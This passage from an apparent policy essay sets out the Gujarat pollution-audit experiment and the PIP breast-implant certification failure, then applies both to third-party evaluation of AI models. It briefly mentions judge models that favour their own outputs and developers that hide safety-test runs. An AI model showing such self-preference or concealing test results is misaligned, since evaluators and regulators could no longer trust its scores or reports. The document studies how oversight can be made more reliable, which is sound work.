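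1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges did not audit these plants themselves.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

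The researchers calculated accuracy from the difference between the two readings of each pollutant:

error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / (standard deviation of the repeat readings)

If an auditor reports 140 units, the college finds 200 and the standard deviation is 100, the error is −0.6, which means the auditor reported too little pollution. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all pollutants on one scale, so the researchers could average the errors into a single score for each auditor.

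### Fewer false reports and less water pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. The table compares the two groups.

| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
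| Treatment | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The treatment cut such false reports by about 80%.

Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up figures that showed plants narrowly complying. Under the ordinary system, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. If the auditors' readings had clustered there because plants spent only as much on filters as they had to, the colleges' readings would have clustered there too.

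Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at plants in the treatment group than at ordinary plants, so the improvement did not come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treatment plants. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the difference comes from a few very dirty plants in the ordinary group. It shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the highest 1% of readings are capped, though the researchers believe those readings were genuine.

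The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the plants that reduced their pollution were the dirtiest. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was slightly over. More honest audits therefore reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them.

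### Which part of the treatment worked

Every plant in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, repeat readings or accuracy bonuses. Testing each part separately would have required many more plants.

The researchers also doubt that the parts would work well alone. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor with a guaranteed fee can still take money from the plant for a good report. If plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in work even with some repeat readings. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory costs has a reason to skip the measurements, whoever assigned the audit.

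The bonuses began only in the second year, so there is some separate evidence on their effect. Reported pollution at treatment plants had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants at the start of that year. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, although something else may have changed for the treatment plants at the same time. There is weaker evidence that the repeat readings mattered too. After a college had recently checked one of a firm's plants, the firm reported more accurately at plants under the ordinary system.

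Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They caution that the results cover only two years, and that over a longer period auditors might start colluding with the people who check them.

### Could the same reform work for AI evaluators?

An AI evaluator who hopes for another contract has a similar reason to be lenient to that of an auditor in Gujarat. Random assignment and central payment would weaken that incentive in either industry, but they would be harder to arrange in AI. Gujarat had dozens of firms that could do the same job, whereas only a few organisations test the most capable AI models, and they have different specialities. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer works. Where auditors need this kind of time, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year.

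Repeat readings are the hardest part to transfer to AI testing. Two laboratories that sample the same pipe by the same method should get similar results, because the water contains a definite amount of each pollutant. Some AI tests have similarly definite results, such as whether a program passes a set of checks or whether a maths answer matches a correct answer key. A regulator could repeat a random fifth of these tests and pay evaluators for accuracy.

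But there is no agreed true value for how flattering a chatbot is, or for whether it gives medical advice cautiously enough. A second evaluator would only add a second opinion, perhaps from a judge model that makes the same mistakes as the first. A bonus based on this comparison would reward evaluators for agreeing with the checker, and the easiest way to agree would be to use the same judge model. Scores could then converge without becoming more accurate, like the "false consensus" that Zhang and colleagues found among their ten judges.

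Kalkar and colleagues suggest giving evaluators cases with known answers. That would avoid this problem, but only for faults that someone had thought to build into the cases.

The Gujarat reform also changed incentives for auditors who already knew how to measure pollution. Better incentives would make an AI evaluator more willing to report self-preference, but an evaluator who doesn't know about the problem could still miss it.

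Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation. They model it on the body that a 2002 law created to oversee the accountants of US public companies. This oversight resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, but the law left companies free to choose and pay their accountants. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform, including the 2002 law, that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

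### Eight announced visits to an implant factory

Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, was a French manufacturer of breast implants. Around 2000, it began filling some of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. EU law required a notified body to assess the company, and PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm.

As Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, the notified body had to audit the manufacturer's quality system, examine the design file and check periodically that the manufacturer still followed the system. The documents PIP gave TÜV described the approved gel. PIP kept its purchases of industrial gel out of its records and falsified invoices.

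According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after doctors noticed that the implants ruptured unusually often. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received them. Because PIP went bankrupt that year, many of the women sued TÜV.

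TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test finished products. It also points out that the French criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. Both may be true, but TÜV could have been deceived and still have checked too little.

### What the EU court decided

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had inspected PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's highest civil court asked the EU court what the medical-device rules required of a notified body.

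In its 2017 *Schmitt* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. But they did have to act with due diligence, and if evidence suggested that a device might not comply with the rules, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are involved to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients could claim compensation.

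The judges reasoned that a notified body could not do its job if it were free to ignore evidence of a problem. But a body that sees only what the manufacturer chooses to show it may never find such evidence. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen think a certifier would be very unlikely to discover a fraud like PIP's through announced inspections alone.

Schmitt lost her case in June 2017. The German court found no breach of duty because her evidence did not show that TÜV knew or should have known about the problem before she received her implants.

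### What the French courts decided

A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015. In 2018, France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, overturned the appeal ruling. Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018) reports that the judges thought TÜV should have checked the implants and raw-material records and made surprise visits.

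Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains that the records mattered because they might have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), a French appeal court later called this discrepancy "obvious" and ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff. A German appeal court had considered the fraud too sophisticated for TÜV to be expected to discover.

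In May 2023, the Cour de cassation (2023) made the general duty set out by the EU court more specific. Once there are signs that a device may not comply, a notified body must examine the devices, check the manufacturer's records of raw-material purchases or make unannounced visits. In a related ruling the same day, the Cour de cassation pointed to an inconsistency in the quantity of gel PIP had ordered.

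Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability in these rulings. TÜV Rheinland stressed that the court had overturned all or part of the earlier appeal judgments and sent the case to another court in Lyon. Both accounts can be true, since judges can uphold a finding of negligence and still overturn other parts of a judgment.

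Two further rulings in 2024 held that the certifier could be liable, according to *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025). In January 2026, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each in final compensation, the news agency EFE reported. This was almost 16 years after the fraud came to light, and the women's lawyer expected further decisions over the next two years.

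### Surprise visits and sample tests become compulsory

The EU adopted a new medical-device regulation in 2017. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen observe that it includes all the duties Schmitt had claimed TÜV already had. A notified body must now:

- make an unannounced visit at least once every five years
- take samples of the product during that visit and check that they match the approved design
- check that the amount of raw material the manufacturer uses fits the number of products it makes.

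The regulation also sets stricter requirements for notified bodies' independence and expertise and increases government supervision of them. None of the changes Verbruggen and van Leeuwen describe stops manufacturers from choosing their notified body. The EU therefore responded to PIP mainly by requiring more checking, while the Gujarat reform also changed who chose and paid the checker.

Some of the new duties may not last. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that the European Commission's plans would largely abolish unannounced audits. Its members earn money from audits, but TÜV's eight announced visits to PIP are a good argument for keeping unannounced ones.

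### What an AI examiner could learn from PIP

The AI Act's Annex VII leaves a gap like the one in *Schmitt*, because a notified body must run its own tests only if it is not satisfied with the provider's. The new medical-device rules provide for sample tests even without suspicion. An examiner of a hiring tool could do something similar by opening an ordinary customer account and submitting résumés written by people.

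Sampling might work better for software than for implants. PIP used industrial gel in some implants and approved gel in others, so an inspector who tested only one could have missed the fraud. If half the implants had contained industrial gel, an inspector who tested five at random would have missed it about 3% of the time. Customers of a hiring tool often all use the same version, so an examiner could test one copy and the results would apply to every customer until the next update.

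Comparing gel purchases with implant sales may also have an equivalent in AI. If a developer reports one run of a safety test but its computing records show twelve, an examiner can ask about the other eleven without understanding the test. However, a developer could falsify such records, as PIP did.

Checks like this expose concealment, but they would not help with the résumé screener, whose company hid nothing.

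A laboratory can also test whether the gel in an implant matches the approved gel, but no laboratory test can show which applicant deserves an interview. An examiner can still check something narrower, such as whether rewording a résumé changes its score.
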